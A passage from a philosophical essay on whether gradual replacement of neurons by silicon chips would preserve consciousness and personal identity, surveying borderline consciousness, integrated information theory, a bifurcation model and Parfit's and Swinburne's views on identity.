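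Mogensen objected that, on Bostrom's view, the experience must vanish suddenly at the last step unless Robot is conscious. But Mogensen uses the handwriting example to defend that kind of sudden ending, so Bostrom could use the example too.

Having half an experience is also different from it being half true that someone has an experience. On Bostrom's view, we could say exactly how much pain Joe was in, and perhaps consider it half as bad as an ordinary headache. But he allows that we might instead call the middle cases indeterminate and use fractions of a mind to describe them more precisely.

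### Can it be unclear whether someone is conscious?

Mogensen's statue is no help if consciousness can't have borderline cases. Simon compares consciousness to a light, which is on if it gives off any glow at all. Someone who has just woken up, confused and half dreaming, is still having an experience. *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a 2021 book by Michael Tye, also compares consciousness to a light, but adds that consciousness must have borderline cases if it is physical.

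In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues that there must be borderline cases of consciousness. Either nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, a sharp line separates conscious things from the rest, or there are borderline cases. He thinks most people should reject the first two options, which leaves a sharp line or borderline cases.

Schwitzgebel argues against a sharp line by pointing out that most scientific theories connect consciousness with something that comes in degrees, such as how widely the brain shares information, much as baldness depends on how much hair someone has. Some changes in nature are sudden, as when water freezes, but even freezing takes time. Freezing also changes many things at once. For example, you can no longer swim in the pond, but you can stand on it. Schwitzgebel sees no sign that so much always changes together when people fall asleep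 or wake up, or between one animal species and the next.

The brain works the same way at every step of the replacement series, so it would be strange for vivid experience to vanish suddenly at one of them. The last conscious patient might instead have only a trace of experience, such as a single grey dot. Schwitzgebel finds this implausible for lizards, whose eyes and brains handle far more detail than that. It is even less plausible for a patient who can still follow a basketball game, and who would be making Joe's mistake of believing that his faded experience is vivid.

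Antony (2008), in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?*, argues that our concept of consciousness is sharp. He thinks that to understand a vague word, we must be able to imagine a series that runs from clear cases through borderline ones. We can do this for baldness by imagining men with less and less hair, but he argues that we have nothing suitable to vary for consciousness. Anything with a point of view is already conscious, and a series based on something physical, such as the number of neurons, assumes a theory that people can reject without misunderstanding the word "conscious".

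Simon's argument is similar. He thinks that for every borderline case there is a description that would show any competent speaker why it is borderline. In some contexts, being 5 feet 10 inches tall makes someone a borderline case of "tall". But philosophers can conceive of zombies, creatures physically just like us that have no experience. If zombies are conceivable, a purely physical description can't show that someone is borderline conscious, because we can always suppose that a creature fitting it has no experience. So even if we understood the word "conscious" perfectly, hearing that chips had replaced half of a patient's neurons wouldn't show us that the patient was borderline conscious. Descriptions of experience don't help either. If someone hears a sound get quieter and quieter, there could still be a definite last moment at which they hear it.

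Schwitzgebel replies that we can't imagine what it is like to be borderline conscious, because if we succeeded, we would be imagining a definite experience. He compares this to looking through a filter that lets us see only people who are definitely bald. We wouldn't see anyone who was borderline bald, but only because the filter hides them.

Schwitzgebel also thinks that we can use a concept successfully without fully understanding it. People in 1500 could talk about gold and living things even if they wrongly guessed that gold shades into lead and that a sharp line separates living from nonliving things. Perhaps we are wrong about consciousness in the same way. Antony allows that our concept might change as we learn more, so Schwitzgebel thinks the two of them may not disagree very deeply. In *Is Consciousness Vague?* (2023), the philosopher Hall also rejected Antony's and Simon's arguments,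 mainly for reasons to do with the logic of vagueness and its connection with knowledge.

According to Schwitzgebel's *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), Tye used to think that consciousness was vague. In his 2021 book, Tye tries to reconcile that view with the view that consciousness is not vague. He proposes that all matter has a basic property, consciousness*, which has no borderline cases. A creature is conscious when matter with this property is arranged in the right way, and it can be indeterminate whether the arrangement is right. As Schwitzgebel describes it, the right arrangement has to do with how the brain shares information, and a silicon brain would share information in the same way. Silicon is matter too, so on Tye's view replacing the neurons seems to remove nothing.

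David Papineau thinks that even the completely silicon brain at the end of the series may be an indeterminate case, not just the brains in the middle. He imagines that traders bring the Inuit a petroleum product that looks and works just like whale oil. The Inuit term for whale oil applies to this product if the term means anything that looks and works that way, but not if it means something that comes from whales. Perhaps nothing in how people had used the term settles which it means. Papineau thinks that "conscious" may be like this, because nothing settles whether it refers to a state of neurons, which the silicon brain lacks, or to the function that those neurons perform, which it keeps.

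Mogensen notes that insisting on a sharp line comes close to begging the question against biological theories. What counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so anyone who thinks consciousness is brain activity has good reason to expect borderline cases of consciousness. Someone who is certain that there are no such cases can conclude instead that consciousness isn't brain activity, but they would also have to reject most other scientific theories of consciousness, since these are vague too.

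### An all-or-nothing soul

If "soul" just means consciousness, borderline cases cause no special difficulty. Someone can say that the patient has a soul at the start and none at the end, even if there is no exact moment when it was lost. Borderline cases are harder for substance dualists who believe the soul is indivisible. According to Perkins, who wrote a dissertation on vagueness and the mind, strong versions of dualism can't accommodate borderline consciousness.

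Goff (2014) similarly argues in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism* that if vagueness is only a feature of language, property dualists must say that it is never vague whether a thing is conscious. One reason is that a basic nonphysical property would presumably be either present or absent, however we used words. The same seems true of an immaterial soul. If it has no parts, it can't be partly one thing and partly another, as a statue can be partly bronze.

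Suppose that a soul either exists or doesn't, and that anyone with a soul is definitely conscious while anyone without one definitely isn't. Then consciousness has no borderline cases. If it does have them, the dualist has to reject at least one of these assumptions.

They could say that the patient's soul is definitely there throughout, but that it becomes indeterminate whether the soul is having any experience. This may be possible, since a thing without parts can still have states that come in degrees. But the operation would then leave the soul in place, as it would on Swinburne's idea that a soul can stop functioning.

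Or they could say that the soul definitely exists but that it becomes unclear whether it still belongs to the patient. If a soul used to act through billions of neurons and now acts through three, there may be no exact answer to whether it is still in the body, even though the soul itself remains whole. So even an indivisible soul needn't leave at an exact point. But wherever the soul is, there should be a definite fact about whether it is having experiences, so this doesn't explain how consciousness itself could be borderline.

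Aquinas's hylomorphism leaves little room for a borderline soul. He held that the soul is the form that makes a living thing the kind of thing it is, and that such a form can't be present to a greater or lesser degree. A modern hylomorphist who accepts that some things are neither clearly alive nor clearly dead would have to disagree with him.

Counting souls could also be a problem. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* describes a mind, based on one in Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice* (2013), whose separate bodies communicate so closely that it is neither definitely one person nor definitely several. If such a mind is possible and every person has exactly one soul, there is no definite number of souls in it. Someone who believes that God creates each soul individually would presumably say that there is a definite number and that God knows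 it.

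## Could a theory of consciousness supply a threshold that is not arbitrary?

A sphere of pure uranium-235 can sustain a nuclear chain reaction once its mass reaches about 50 kilograms. Physicists can explain that figure, though it looks as arbitrary as a threshold of half the brain. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split other atoms or escape through the surface. If each split causes fewer than one further split on average, the reaction dies out. Fewer neutrons escape from a larger sphere, and at about 50 kilograms the average reaches one. The critical average is one whatever the shape of the metal and whatever surrounds it, though the critical mass depends on both.

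An exact threshold for consciousness could be just as respectable if a well-supported theory predicted it.

### A sudden collapse

If you slowly press the domed lid of a jam jar, it bends a little and then snaps inwards. In *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, Sebastián and Martínez (2024) warn against the assumption, common among philosophers, that an abrupt change must have an abrupt cause. The important feature of many systems, they argue, is the stable state they settle into, and a small change can remove that state and send the system to a very different one.

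They apply this to the fading qualia argument with an equation that Mogensen reproduces:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Here H is how vivid a person's experience is, dH/dt is how fast the vividness is changing, and L tracks the number of active neurons. L can be negative, so it must be a score based on that number, not the number itself.

Vividness is steady when dH/dt is zero. One solution is H = 0, which means no experience. Dividing the right-hand side by H gives the others:

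L + H² − H⁴ = 0, so H² = [1 ± √(1 + 4L)] / 2

If L is below −1/4, the number under the square root is negative, and the only steady state is no experience. At exactly −1/4, H² is 1/2 and H is about 0.71. Between −1/4 and 0, there are two positive solutions. The higher one is stable, so vividness returns to it after a small disturbance. The lower one is unstable, so vividness rises to the higher value if it starts just above the lower one and falls to zero if it starts just below.

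Suppose, purely for illustration, that L is the fraction of neurons remaining minus one half.

| Neurons remaining | L | Stable values of H |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 1.17 |
| 60% | 0.1 | 1.04 |
| 40% | −0.1 | 0.94 or 0 |
| 30% | −0.2 | 0.85 or 0 |
| 20% | −0.3 | 0 |

As the surgeon replaces neurons, vividness falls slowly from 1.17 to 0.71. Just below 25 per cent, the vivid state disappears and vividness drops to zero.

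In the equation, if the surgeon puts the neurons back, zero experience remains stable until L reaches 0, which on this scale means 50 per cent of the original neurons. A patient with 40 per cent of their neurons could therefore have vivid experience or none, depending on whether the number had been falling or rising. This partly answers Chalmers's worry that a surgeon could turn experience on and off by swapping a single neuron, because putting back the last neuron removed wouldn't restore the experience.

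But it also creates a problem, because two patients could have the same neurons and chips, all doing exactly the same things, while only one was conscious. A jam jar lid can have two stable positions under the same pressure, but we can see which one it is in. The patients' histories would have to leave either a trace that made no difference to how any neuron or chip behaved, or no trace at all.

Mogensen's main objection is that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think experience follows this equation. They say only that we shouldn't rule this out. The equation produces a threshold at −1/4, but nobody has made the measurements needed to convert that into a number of neurons.

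He also points out that H still passes through every value between 0.71 and zero as it falls, and that the equation doesn't determine whether this takes a millisecond or a month without an assumption about its units of time. During the fall, the patient would be in Joe's position, sincerely describing bright uniforms while the colours faded. On the scale used here, the colours would already have lost about two fifths of their vividness before the fall began. Only the set of stable states changes abruptly, and Mogensen doubts that stability is a quantity in the sense Chalmers meant when he said that quantities vary continuously. Consciousness also couldn't require stability, because someone with any vividness at all is having an experience, even if it is about to fade.

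### Integrated information

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has developed since 2004, at least specifies what should be measured. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, start from features that they take every experience to have. For example, each experience is specific, because it differs from countless others, and unified, because nobody sees the left half of a page separately from the right. They conclude that a physical system can have these features only if its parts affect one another so thoroughly that the whole does more than the parts could separately. The theory's measure of this is Φ (phi).

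Suppose two units, A and B, each copy the other's previous state. If A is now on and B is off, then A was off before and B was on. This rules out three of the four possible earlier states, which is two bits of information. If we cut the wires in both directions, we can't infer anything about the earlier state from the current one. A simple version of the measure gives this pair a Φ of two bits, although recent versions are more complicated. If B copied A but A didn't respond to B, cutting the connection from B to A would change nothing, so the pair would have no Φ in current versions. In general, we calculate Φ by finding the cut that makes the least difference and measuring that difference.

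The calculation includes what each part could do as well as what it is doing. A silent neuron counts because its silence makes some earlier and later states more likely than others. If a surgeon disables the same neuron, it stays silent but no longer counts.

This measure doesn't depend on whether a system is made of carbon. *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia* quotes the theory's claim that a mechanism with integrated information will be conscious "no matter whether it is organic or not", and *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as us if its causal structure was similar enough to ours. But Tononi and Koch think that an ordinary computer simulating every neuron in a brain would experience next to nothing. The theory applies to the physical machine, and running a different program doesn't change how its transistors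 are connected. Each transistor depends directly on only a few others, so the computer probably breaks up into many tiny systems with very little Φ. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues illustrated this in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024) by modelling a very small computer that simulates an integrated system. The computer's causal structure was nothing like the simulated system's.

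The theory therefore treats two versions of the operation very differently. In Chalmers's version, each chip takes a neuron's place and connects to the same neighbours, so the final brain might have as much Φ as the original. In Moravec's version, a computer beside the operating table takes over the neurons' work, and Φ should drop to almost nothing. Both patients end up with no living neurons, so the biological share of the brain's mass can't be what matters to the theory. *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that the properties this theory requires are neither computational nor distinctively biological.

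Even Chalmers's version isn't a clear case, because a chip might contain an ordinary processor that breaks up into tiny systems. The theory's answer then depends on whether we should treat the chip as one unit or as millions of transistors. Its rule is to choose the level of detail that gives the most Φ. Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, object that two levels could tie.

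### Only the maximum counts

Parts of the brain have Φ of their own, so one head would otherwise contain many overlapping minds. The theory prevents this with a rule that among overlapping systems, only the one with the most Φ is conscious.

Tononi and Koch use this to predict what would happen if someone gradually weakened the 200 million fibres that join the two halves of the brain. The Φ of the whole brain would fall until it was lower than the Φ of each half alone. At that moment, a minimal change in the traffic between the halves would split one conscious mind into two.

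The same rule would apply during gradual replacement. Suppose the whole brain has a Φ of 100 and its right hemisphere alone has 60, and the surgeon moves the left hemisphere's work to an external computer, neuron by neuron. The Φ of the whole falls gradually, and when it drops below 60, the right hemisphere becomes the conscious system. The patient's experience suddenly loses everything that the left hemisphere contributed, probably including half of the visual field, although the patient keeps describing the whole room.

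This threshold isn't arbitrary if the theory is true. It is like the moment in a vote count when one candidate overtakes another, which is sudden even though the votes arrive one at a time. Chalmers argued that continuous laws can't produce a discontinuity, but a law that picks out the largest of several quantities can do so even if each quantity varies continuously. He could reply that such a law would be an odd addition to physics.

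*The Problem with Phi* (Cerullo, 2015) reports Schwitzgebel's complaint that the rule looks like a patch, added because the theory would otherwise imply that things like the United States are conscious. In Schwitzgebel's example, if a tiny organism became part of a person's brain and formed a larger conscious system with more Φ than the brain alone, the person would lose consciousness and have no way of noticing.

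The theory also gives no point at which the last of the patient's experience disappears. At the jumps it predicts, a different system becomes the conscious one. Φ comes in degrees, and a few living neurons that affect one another could still have a little Φ. So the theory doesn't support the claim that consciousness ends when half the brain is silicon.

### A theorist with a simulated brain

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, imagines Tononi himself undergoing a gradual replacement. Without his knowledge, microscopic robots pass his neurons' signals to an external computer, which simulates more and more of his brain. Eventually the computer also simulates the connections between his neurons, because their physical loops might otherwise preserve Φ. The resulting person, Twin Tononi, still defends his theory and insists that he is conscious.

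Someone then shows Twin Tononi a scan that reveals the truth. He can refuse to believe the scan, admit that he isn't conscious, or give up the theory. Shanahan expects him to give up the theory, since Tononi and Koch say their own consciousness is the one thing they are certain of. To keep their view, the real Tononi and Koch must say that Twin Tononi is wrong to think he is conscious.

This is awkward for them, but it doesn't show that Twin Tononi is conscious. He is built to react as Tononi would, so his change of mind shows only that Tononi would also change his mind if he saw such a scan.

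In another version, somebody tortures Twin Tononi and then switches the living neurons back on. Tononi complains, though he could say he is remembering pain he never felt. Shanahan then offers him $10,000 to go through it again, this time with the memory erased before the switch back. If the theory is true, nobody suffers and Tononi loses nothing by accepting. Shanahan doubts that even a committed and penniless supporter would accept. But a person who was only 90 per cent sure of the theory might refuse simply to avoid the remaining risk of being tortured.

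His best argument concerns self-knowledge. Tononi and his twin both say they are conscious, and the same chain of causes and effects leads each of them to say it. The amount of Φ plays no part in that chain, and Tononi doesn't base his claim on a measurement of his own Φ. So it is hard to see why Tononi is any more justified than his twin in making it.

A defender can reply that evolution links the two. In simulations that Tononi and Koch describe, simple creatures evolved over 60,000 generations to find their way through mazes, and the better adapted ones had more integrated information. If evolution tends to build clever brains this way, creatures that evolved to talk about their experience will usually have experience, but computers that imitate them need not. This explains why Tononi's claim would be reliable, but not how he could know that he was Tononi and not the twin.

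Cerullo uses Chalmers's arguments against integrated information theory. He imagines tiny robots that replace the neurons and are linked by radio to an ordinary computer, which does the computing with a program that contains no loops. Under the theory, this patient has no Φ, so experience must fade or suddenly vanish during the replacement, or "dance" in and out if someone switches back and forth between the neurons and the computer. Cerullo says the patient would be aware of the fading but unable to report it. This patient resembles Searle's more than Chalmers's Joe, and Chalmers had already argued that nothing in the brain could support such awareness.

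Chalmers's own version is more troubling for the theory, because if Φ falls gradually, some patients in the middle will be conscious but badly wrong about their experience. However, Cerullo's final patient may not be a functional isomorph. A program without loops can give the same responses as a brain while its parts interact in a different pattern, and Chalmers's principle doesn't cover systems that match only in behaviour.

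### Can anyone test the theory?

Any network with loops has a counterpart without them that gives the same responses, at least for a limited time. Critics have used this fact since 2019 in the unfolding argument. Both networks would produce identical reports in every experiment, yet a theory that ties consciousness to loops treats only the first as conscious. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) concludes that theories of this kind are either untestable or already false.

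In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025) defends the theory. She thinks the critics ignore the role of first-person experience. Healthy adults can confirm that their reports match what they experience, which justifies trusting those reports in experiments. There is no similar support for the reports of a system whose mechanisms have been replaced. She thinks scientists should judge theories by how well they explain human experience, then apply the best one to harder cases.

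That is a reasonable way to do science, but the evidence so far does little to single out this theory. Researchers can send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how complex the electrical response is. According to Tononi and Koch, the complexity fell in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and after severe brain damage in every person tested by 2014. The theory also explains why the cerebellum contributes so little to consciousness despite its many neurons, since its modules work largely independently. In reply, Cerullo invented a rival theory on which consciousness is information travelling in loops. He didn't intend anyone to believe it, but it makes the same predictions about the cerebellum and split brains.

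Nobody can calculate Φ for a brain. Albantakis says researchers usually analyse models of three to six units, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of units. There are about 10^90 ways to divide the 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* into just two groups, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The theory also gives strange results for simple systems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have more Φ than a human brain, even though it does nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted this and said such a grid could be conscious. He argued that intuition is a poor guide to unfamiliar cases. That is true, but it means the theory has to rely on evidence from familiar ones.

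Scientists are divided over integrated information theory. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) calls it one of the most well-established theories of consciousness, while some critics consider it unscientific. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of rival theories, published an experiment on 256 people that compared it with global workspace theory. The results supported some predictions of each theory and contradicted others.

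### Thresholds set by function

According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for many specialised processes to use it. This theory also allows for thresholds. If an anaesthetic stops the broadcasting, the patient loses consciousness, and doctors can see that the patient has stopped responding.

Gradual replacement crosses no such threshold, because the chips broadcast whatever the neurons would have broadcast. Mogensen notes that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, a leading defender of the theory, sees no reason why a simulation of the right brain architecture wouldn't be conscious. If the theory is true and applies to any system with a workspace, no percentage of silicon would end consciousness.

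Some supporters apply the theory only to healthy adult humans, and in that form it has no implications for the patient after the first few chips. Albantakis also complains that nobody has specified what counts as a workspace. Two neurons connected to a tiny looped network seem to meet the stated conditions, but most supporters don't want to call that conscious. She considers it unscientific to exclude such cases by adding a minimum size, or a requirement that the system be biological, that explains nothing else. The same criticism applies to adding a minimum percentage of living tissue just to avoid calling a silicon brain conscious.

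### What a principled threshold would need

A principled threshold needs a quantity that matters to consciousness, a reason why a particular value of it makes the difference, and evidence that doesn't depend on what the patient says. Sebastián and Martínez's equation explains why a collapse would come at L = −1/4, but nothing supports the claim that vividness depends on neurons in this way. Integrated information theory offers a quantity and a reason, since a system loses its consciousness when an overlapping system comes to have more integrated information. Someone who thinks consciousness requires metabolism would have to say how much and why.

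Evidence is the hardest of these to supply. The magnetic pulse test seems promising because the patient doesn't have to answer questions, but researchers learned to interpret it by testing people with living brains whose reports they trusted. If the chips respond to the pulse exactly as neurons would, the patient's score will stay the same. If they don't respond, the score will fall, but that would show only that the chips differ from neurons.

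A better test would change the quantity in a living brain while leaving everything else alone. Albantakis mentions a prediction that researchers are now examining, that silent neurons can contribute to experience. If an experimenter briefly disabled some already silent neurons while a volunteer looked at a blue wall, the volunteer's experience could change, according to integrated information theory. But if every other neuron behaved as before, the volunteer would still describe the wall in the same way, as would the patient after each replacement.

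## Would the person at the end be the same person?

If scientists trusted a theory of consciousness that implied the silicon brain has vivid experiences, some people would accept that conclusion and still say the soul had gone. They would mean that the patient who came in for the operation no longer exists and somebody else now has the patient's memories.

### Conscious, but someone else

A copy of a person can be conscious without being that person. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a machine on Earth that records the state of every cell in his body, destroys the body, and sends the record to Mars by radio. A machine there uses new organic matter to build an exact copy of him, down to a shaving cut on his lip. Later, a newer scanner leaves him alive but damages his heart, so that he will die within days. He talks by video link to the copy, who promises to look after his family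 and finish his book.

Parfit's copy consists of ordinary living tissue, so there is no special reason to doubt that he is conscious. But the copy feels nothing when Parfit pinches himself, and he will go on living when Parfit's heart fails, so they are two people. The same would be true if surgeons built a silicon copy of a patient's brain in the next room and left the patient unharmed. Even someone certain that the copy was conscious wouldn't think it was the patient.

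Parfit distinguishes qualitative identity, which means being exactly alike, from numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. Two white billiard balls can be exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it looks different but is still the same ball. The person at the end of the replacement remembers the same childhood as the person at the start, which makes them alike in that respect but doesn't settle whether they are numerically identical.

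### Parfit's spectra

Parfit examines this kind of identity by imagining ranges of operations, which he calls spectra. In the Psychological Spectrum, a surgeon flips switches in Parfit's brain. Each switch removes a few of Parfit's memories, adds a few of Napoleon's, or makes his character slightly more like Napoleon's. It is hard to believe that any one switch could end Parfit's existence. But if none could, Parfit would survive even after the surgeon had flipped them all and none of his own memories or character remained. This suggests that keeping the same brain is enough for survival.

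The Physical Spectrum suggests the opposite. In this thought experiment, scientists replace some percentage of the cells in Parfit's brain and body, such as 1, 50 or 99 per cent, with exact living duplicates. At the far end, they destroy his whole brain and body and then build a copy.

Each percentage in Parfit's spectrum is the share replaced in a single, separate operation he might undergo, rather than a stage in one long replacement like Chalmers's. Parfit accepts that a brain and body could survive a complete change of matter if it happened slowly enough, as a ship can survive fifty years of repairs.

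If Parfit would survive the 1 per cent operation but the copy at the far end would be someone else, and if there is always a definite answer, there must be a critical percentage above which he would not survive. Someone could say that only one crucial part of the brain matters, but surgeons could replace different percentages of that part too.

Parfit points out that nobody could discover the critical percentage by experiment. He could have half his cells replaced and promise to report what happened, but whoever woke up would be inclined to believe that he was Parfit. This is true at every percentage, so the report would not show whether Parfit had survived. For the same reason, a patient whose neurons had been replaced with perfect chips could not establish whether they were still the same person.

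We could avoid the critical percentage by saying that Parfit survives every one of these operations, which he thinks most people find the least implausible answer. But we can't give that answer in his Combined Spectrum, where the new cells come with some of the memories and features of the film star Greta Garbo at age 30, instead of duplicating Parfit's own cells. As the percentage rises, whoever wakes up is less like Parfit and more like Garbo. At the far end, scientists destroy him and build a copy of her, who is clearly not Parfit.

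Either one more cell and one more small psychological change somewhere in this range determine whether the person survives, or some cases have no definite answer. Parfit finds the sharp line much harder to believe. He concludes that in the middle cases, "Will that person be me?" is an empty question, like asking whether a club that closed and later reopened is the same club or a new one just like it. Once we know who the members are and what the rules say, there is nothing more to find out.

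On this view, which he calls reductionism, a person's existence consists in the existence of a brain and body and a series of connected thoughts, experiences and actions, with no separate thing such as a soul.

Parfit accepts that souls are possible and that the idea is meaningful. If an immaterial soul carried our memories and character, surgeons in the Combined Spectrum could put in more and more of Garbo's cells and the patient would remain completely like Parfit, until at some percentage every trace of him disappeared at once. They could find that percentage by operating. But the evidence we have is that memory and character depend on the brain and can be lost by degrees. A believer can say instead that the soul carries neither, but then one soul could replace another overnight without anyone noticing, including the person who woke up.

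Someone who dislikes indeterminate cases could decide that the person survives if surgeons replace less than half of the cells and dies if they replace more. Parfit has no objection to this as a way of speaking, but he thinks it would be irrational to care which side of the line a case falls on. A patient would have to regard replacing 49 per cent as no worse than a night's sleep and replacing 51 per cent as nearly as bad as death, because of an arbitrary line. Parfit thinks what matters is whether someone in the future will be connected to us by memory, intention and character, whatever causes the connection, and he concludes that identity itself is not what matters.

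The idea that your own survival could be indeterminate is hard to accept. Suppose that whoever wakes up will be in agony. It seems that either you will feel the pain or you won't. Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy* (2023) sets out a similar argument. If it were indeterminate whether I am the person in a white room, it would be indeterminate whether I see the room. But whether I see the room can't be indeterminate, so whether I am that person can't be either.

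A reductionist can reply that it may be indeterminate whether I see the room. The person in the room definitely sees it, but it may be indeterminate whether that person is me. Weber also explains, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, that this seems impossible because we usually imagine our own future from the inside, by picturing what we will see and feel. An indeterminate case can't be pictured this way but might still be possible, as Schwitzgebel said of borderline consciousness.

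### Swinburne's divided brain

Swinburne (2004), in *The Possibility of Life after Death*, argues that there must be a definite answer and that only a soul could determine it. He imagines that surgeons divide his brain and put each half into an emptied skull, adding any missing parts from another brain, such as his identical twin's. Both people who wake up would probably behave somewhat like him and claim his memories. They can't both be Swinburne, because then they would be the same person as each other, and they live separate lives. So he is the person with the left half, the person with the right half, or neither, and we wouldn't know which even if we knew where every atom had gone.

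Swinburne then supposes that the surgeon is mad, and will give one of the two people ten million dollars and torture the other. The surgeon lets Swinburne choose beforehand which half-brain gets the money. Swinburne thinks there is obviously a fact about whether he will be rich or in agony, but either choice is a risk, even though he already knows everything that will happen to his body. He concludes that the missing fact must be about an immaterial part of him, which he calls the soul.

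Mellor (2004), in *Reply to Richard Swinburne*, asks us to imagine that the planet Venus splits in two and that each half gathers material until it is just like the original. We can't tell from the original planet which of the two, if either, is Venus, but we wouldn't settle the question by supposing that Venus has a soul. Mellor sees no reason to do so for people either. If Swinburne were divided into two people, Mellor is inclined to say that neither would be Swinburne.

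The comparison with a planet shows that an unanswered question about identity doesn't by itself require a soul. People still seem different from planets, though. We can settle a planet's identity by convention because the answer makes no difference to the planet, but no convention seems able to decide whether Swinburne will be the one who is tortured.

Parfit's view gives a better answer to the mad surgeon. He says that when someone's brain is divided, their relation to each of the two resulting people contains everything needed for ordinary survival. Each person has half of the brain and remembers the whole of the original life. If Parfit is right, Swinburne isn't gambling, because whatever he chooses, he has as much reason to dread the torture and look forward to the money as he would if he were going to receive both tomorrow.

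Swinburne also considers whether "I" might refer to something material without our realizing it, as people once used two names for Venus without knowing they were the same planet. He replies that we must at least know what kind of thing we are talking about. In *Swinburne on Substance Dualism*, Baker (2014) objects to this idea as he developed it in a later book. She says she uses the word "I" perfectly well without believing that she is an immaterial substance. People can also talk about arthritis without knowing exactly what makes something arthritis. If we can use "I" without knowing what we are, our failure to work out where Swinburne went may come from that ignorance and not from a missing immaterial part.

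If Swinburne's argument succeeds, there is a definite answer to whether the patient would survive the replacement, but the argument doesn't help anyone find it. In a shorter version on OUPblog, Swinburne says that the soul normally goes where the brain goes, but that nobody can know where it goes in abnormal conditions, such as when surgeons divide the brain. Turning a brain into silicon is at least as abnormal as dividing it.

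In *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity*, Pruss agrees that questions about who someone is must have answers, because a person is responsible for an act only if they are the one who did it. He argues that robots are probably not persons, since there is no fact about whether a robot still exists while it is switched off. Someone could extend this argument to the replacement patient, whose silicon brain could also be switched off temporarily. Either the patient has a soul that determines whether they still exist during that time, or the patient is no longer a person. But a reductionist would reject Pruss's starting point and say that some questions about who a human being is have no answer either.

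### Animals, memories and bodies

Animalists hold that each of us is a human animal and exists for as long as that animal is alive. They can point out that an animal is sitting in your chair and seems to be thinking. If you were something other than that animal, there would be two thinkers in the chair.

Weber explains that on the standard version of animalism, the brain isn't essential to the organism's survival. In Chalmers's version of the operation, the rest of the body stays alive, so the animal, and therefore the patient, may survive. In Moravec's version, the old body dies, so the patient dies too.

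An animalist who believes silicon can't support experience could therefore say that Chalmers's patient still exists but feels nothing. The copy on Mars is the reverse case, because he is conscious but isn't Parfit.

The main objection to animalism is that if surgeons removed everything except your brain and kept it working normally, you would apparently still be there, thinking. Some animalists reply that the organism would survive too, because the brain maintains the abilities that are distinctive of human beings. Animalists who give this reply can't treat the replacement patient's brain as just another organ, so they have to decide whether the silicon brain is still the patient's brain.

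Other philosophers think that a person lasts as long as their mental life does. On these psychological views, you are the person who wakes up tomorrow because that person's memories, intentions and character come from yours. Weber distinguishes a narrow version, which requires the same brain to cause this continuity, from a wide version, which allows any cause. On the wide version, the replacement patient survives, and so does a traveller the machine sends to Mars.

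The wide version has a problem if the machine makes two copies, because both would continue the traveller's mental life and they can't both be the traveller. Supporters can add that the continuity must not branch, but then the traveller's survival depends on whether the machine makes a second copy. Parfit's view that identity isn't what matters makes this less disturbing, since the traveller's connection to the first copy is just as good whether or not there is a second.

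In *A Materialist Model of Christian Resurrection*, Baker offers another way for someone to survive without a soul. Baker holds that a person must always have a body, but not always the same one. A body constitutes a person without being identical to them, much as a piece of marble constitutes a statue. On this view, a person must also always have a first-person perspective. In infants, this is a capacity for consciousness and for thoughts and aims directed at things. As people learn language, it becomes the ability to think of oneself as oneself.

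Baker points out that some people already have cochlear implants, artificial hearts and devices connected to their brains. She thinks people could keep adding artificial parts until the body was no longer organic, as in the case Dew quoted. The replacement patient could survive in the same way, provided that the silicon brain supports a capacity for consciousness. If it doesn't, the result on her view is not a person.

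Baker admits that she can't say anything informative about what makes a later first-person perspective the same one, only that it is the same if it belongs to the same person. In a response published with Baker's essay, the philosopher Dean Zimmerman says he can't make sense of such a brute fact about something made of atoms. A restaurant can move across town when its owners sign a contract, without any bricks moving, but only because it has no weight or shape of its own apart from the building it occupies, and Zimmerman doesn't think people are like that.

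Zimmerman's objection is strongest against the case Baker cares about most, in which God gives a dead person an entirely new body. It is weaker against neuron replacement, where the patient has one body throughout. But Baker's view only allows that the patient could be the same person at the end, and doesn't provide a way to tell whether they are.

### Does it matter how fast the surgeon works?

Many people who would refuse to let a machine destroy and copy their brain feel safer about gradual replacement. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) argue that this preference has no basis. In scan-and-copy, technicians freeze the brain, slice it, scan it and build an artificial brain from the data. Wiley and Koene suppose that this produces the same silicon brain, atom for atom, as gradual replacement. They then use a third procedure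 as an intermediate case between the two, in which chips take over from all the neurons at the same instant.

Wiley and Koene begin by comparing instant replacement with scan-and-copy, which puts the new brain somewhere else. Replacement also moves the brain's functions, because a chip can't occupy exactly the same place as its neuron. Each neuron's function moves by perhaps 10 to 100 microns, which adds up to between 1,000 and 10,000 kilometres across a hundred billion neurons. Wiley and Koene ask why a few more metres across a room should matter. If distance did matter, there would have to be either a precise distance at which the person was lost or a range over which the result was partly the old person and partly a new one.

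The total distance is a poor argument. If everyone in a city takes one step to the left, the steps may add up to hundreds of kilometres, but the city has hardly moved. The question of where the line could be is harder to answer, since nobody has explained why being ten metres away should make someone a different person.

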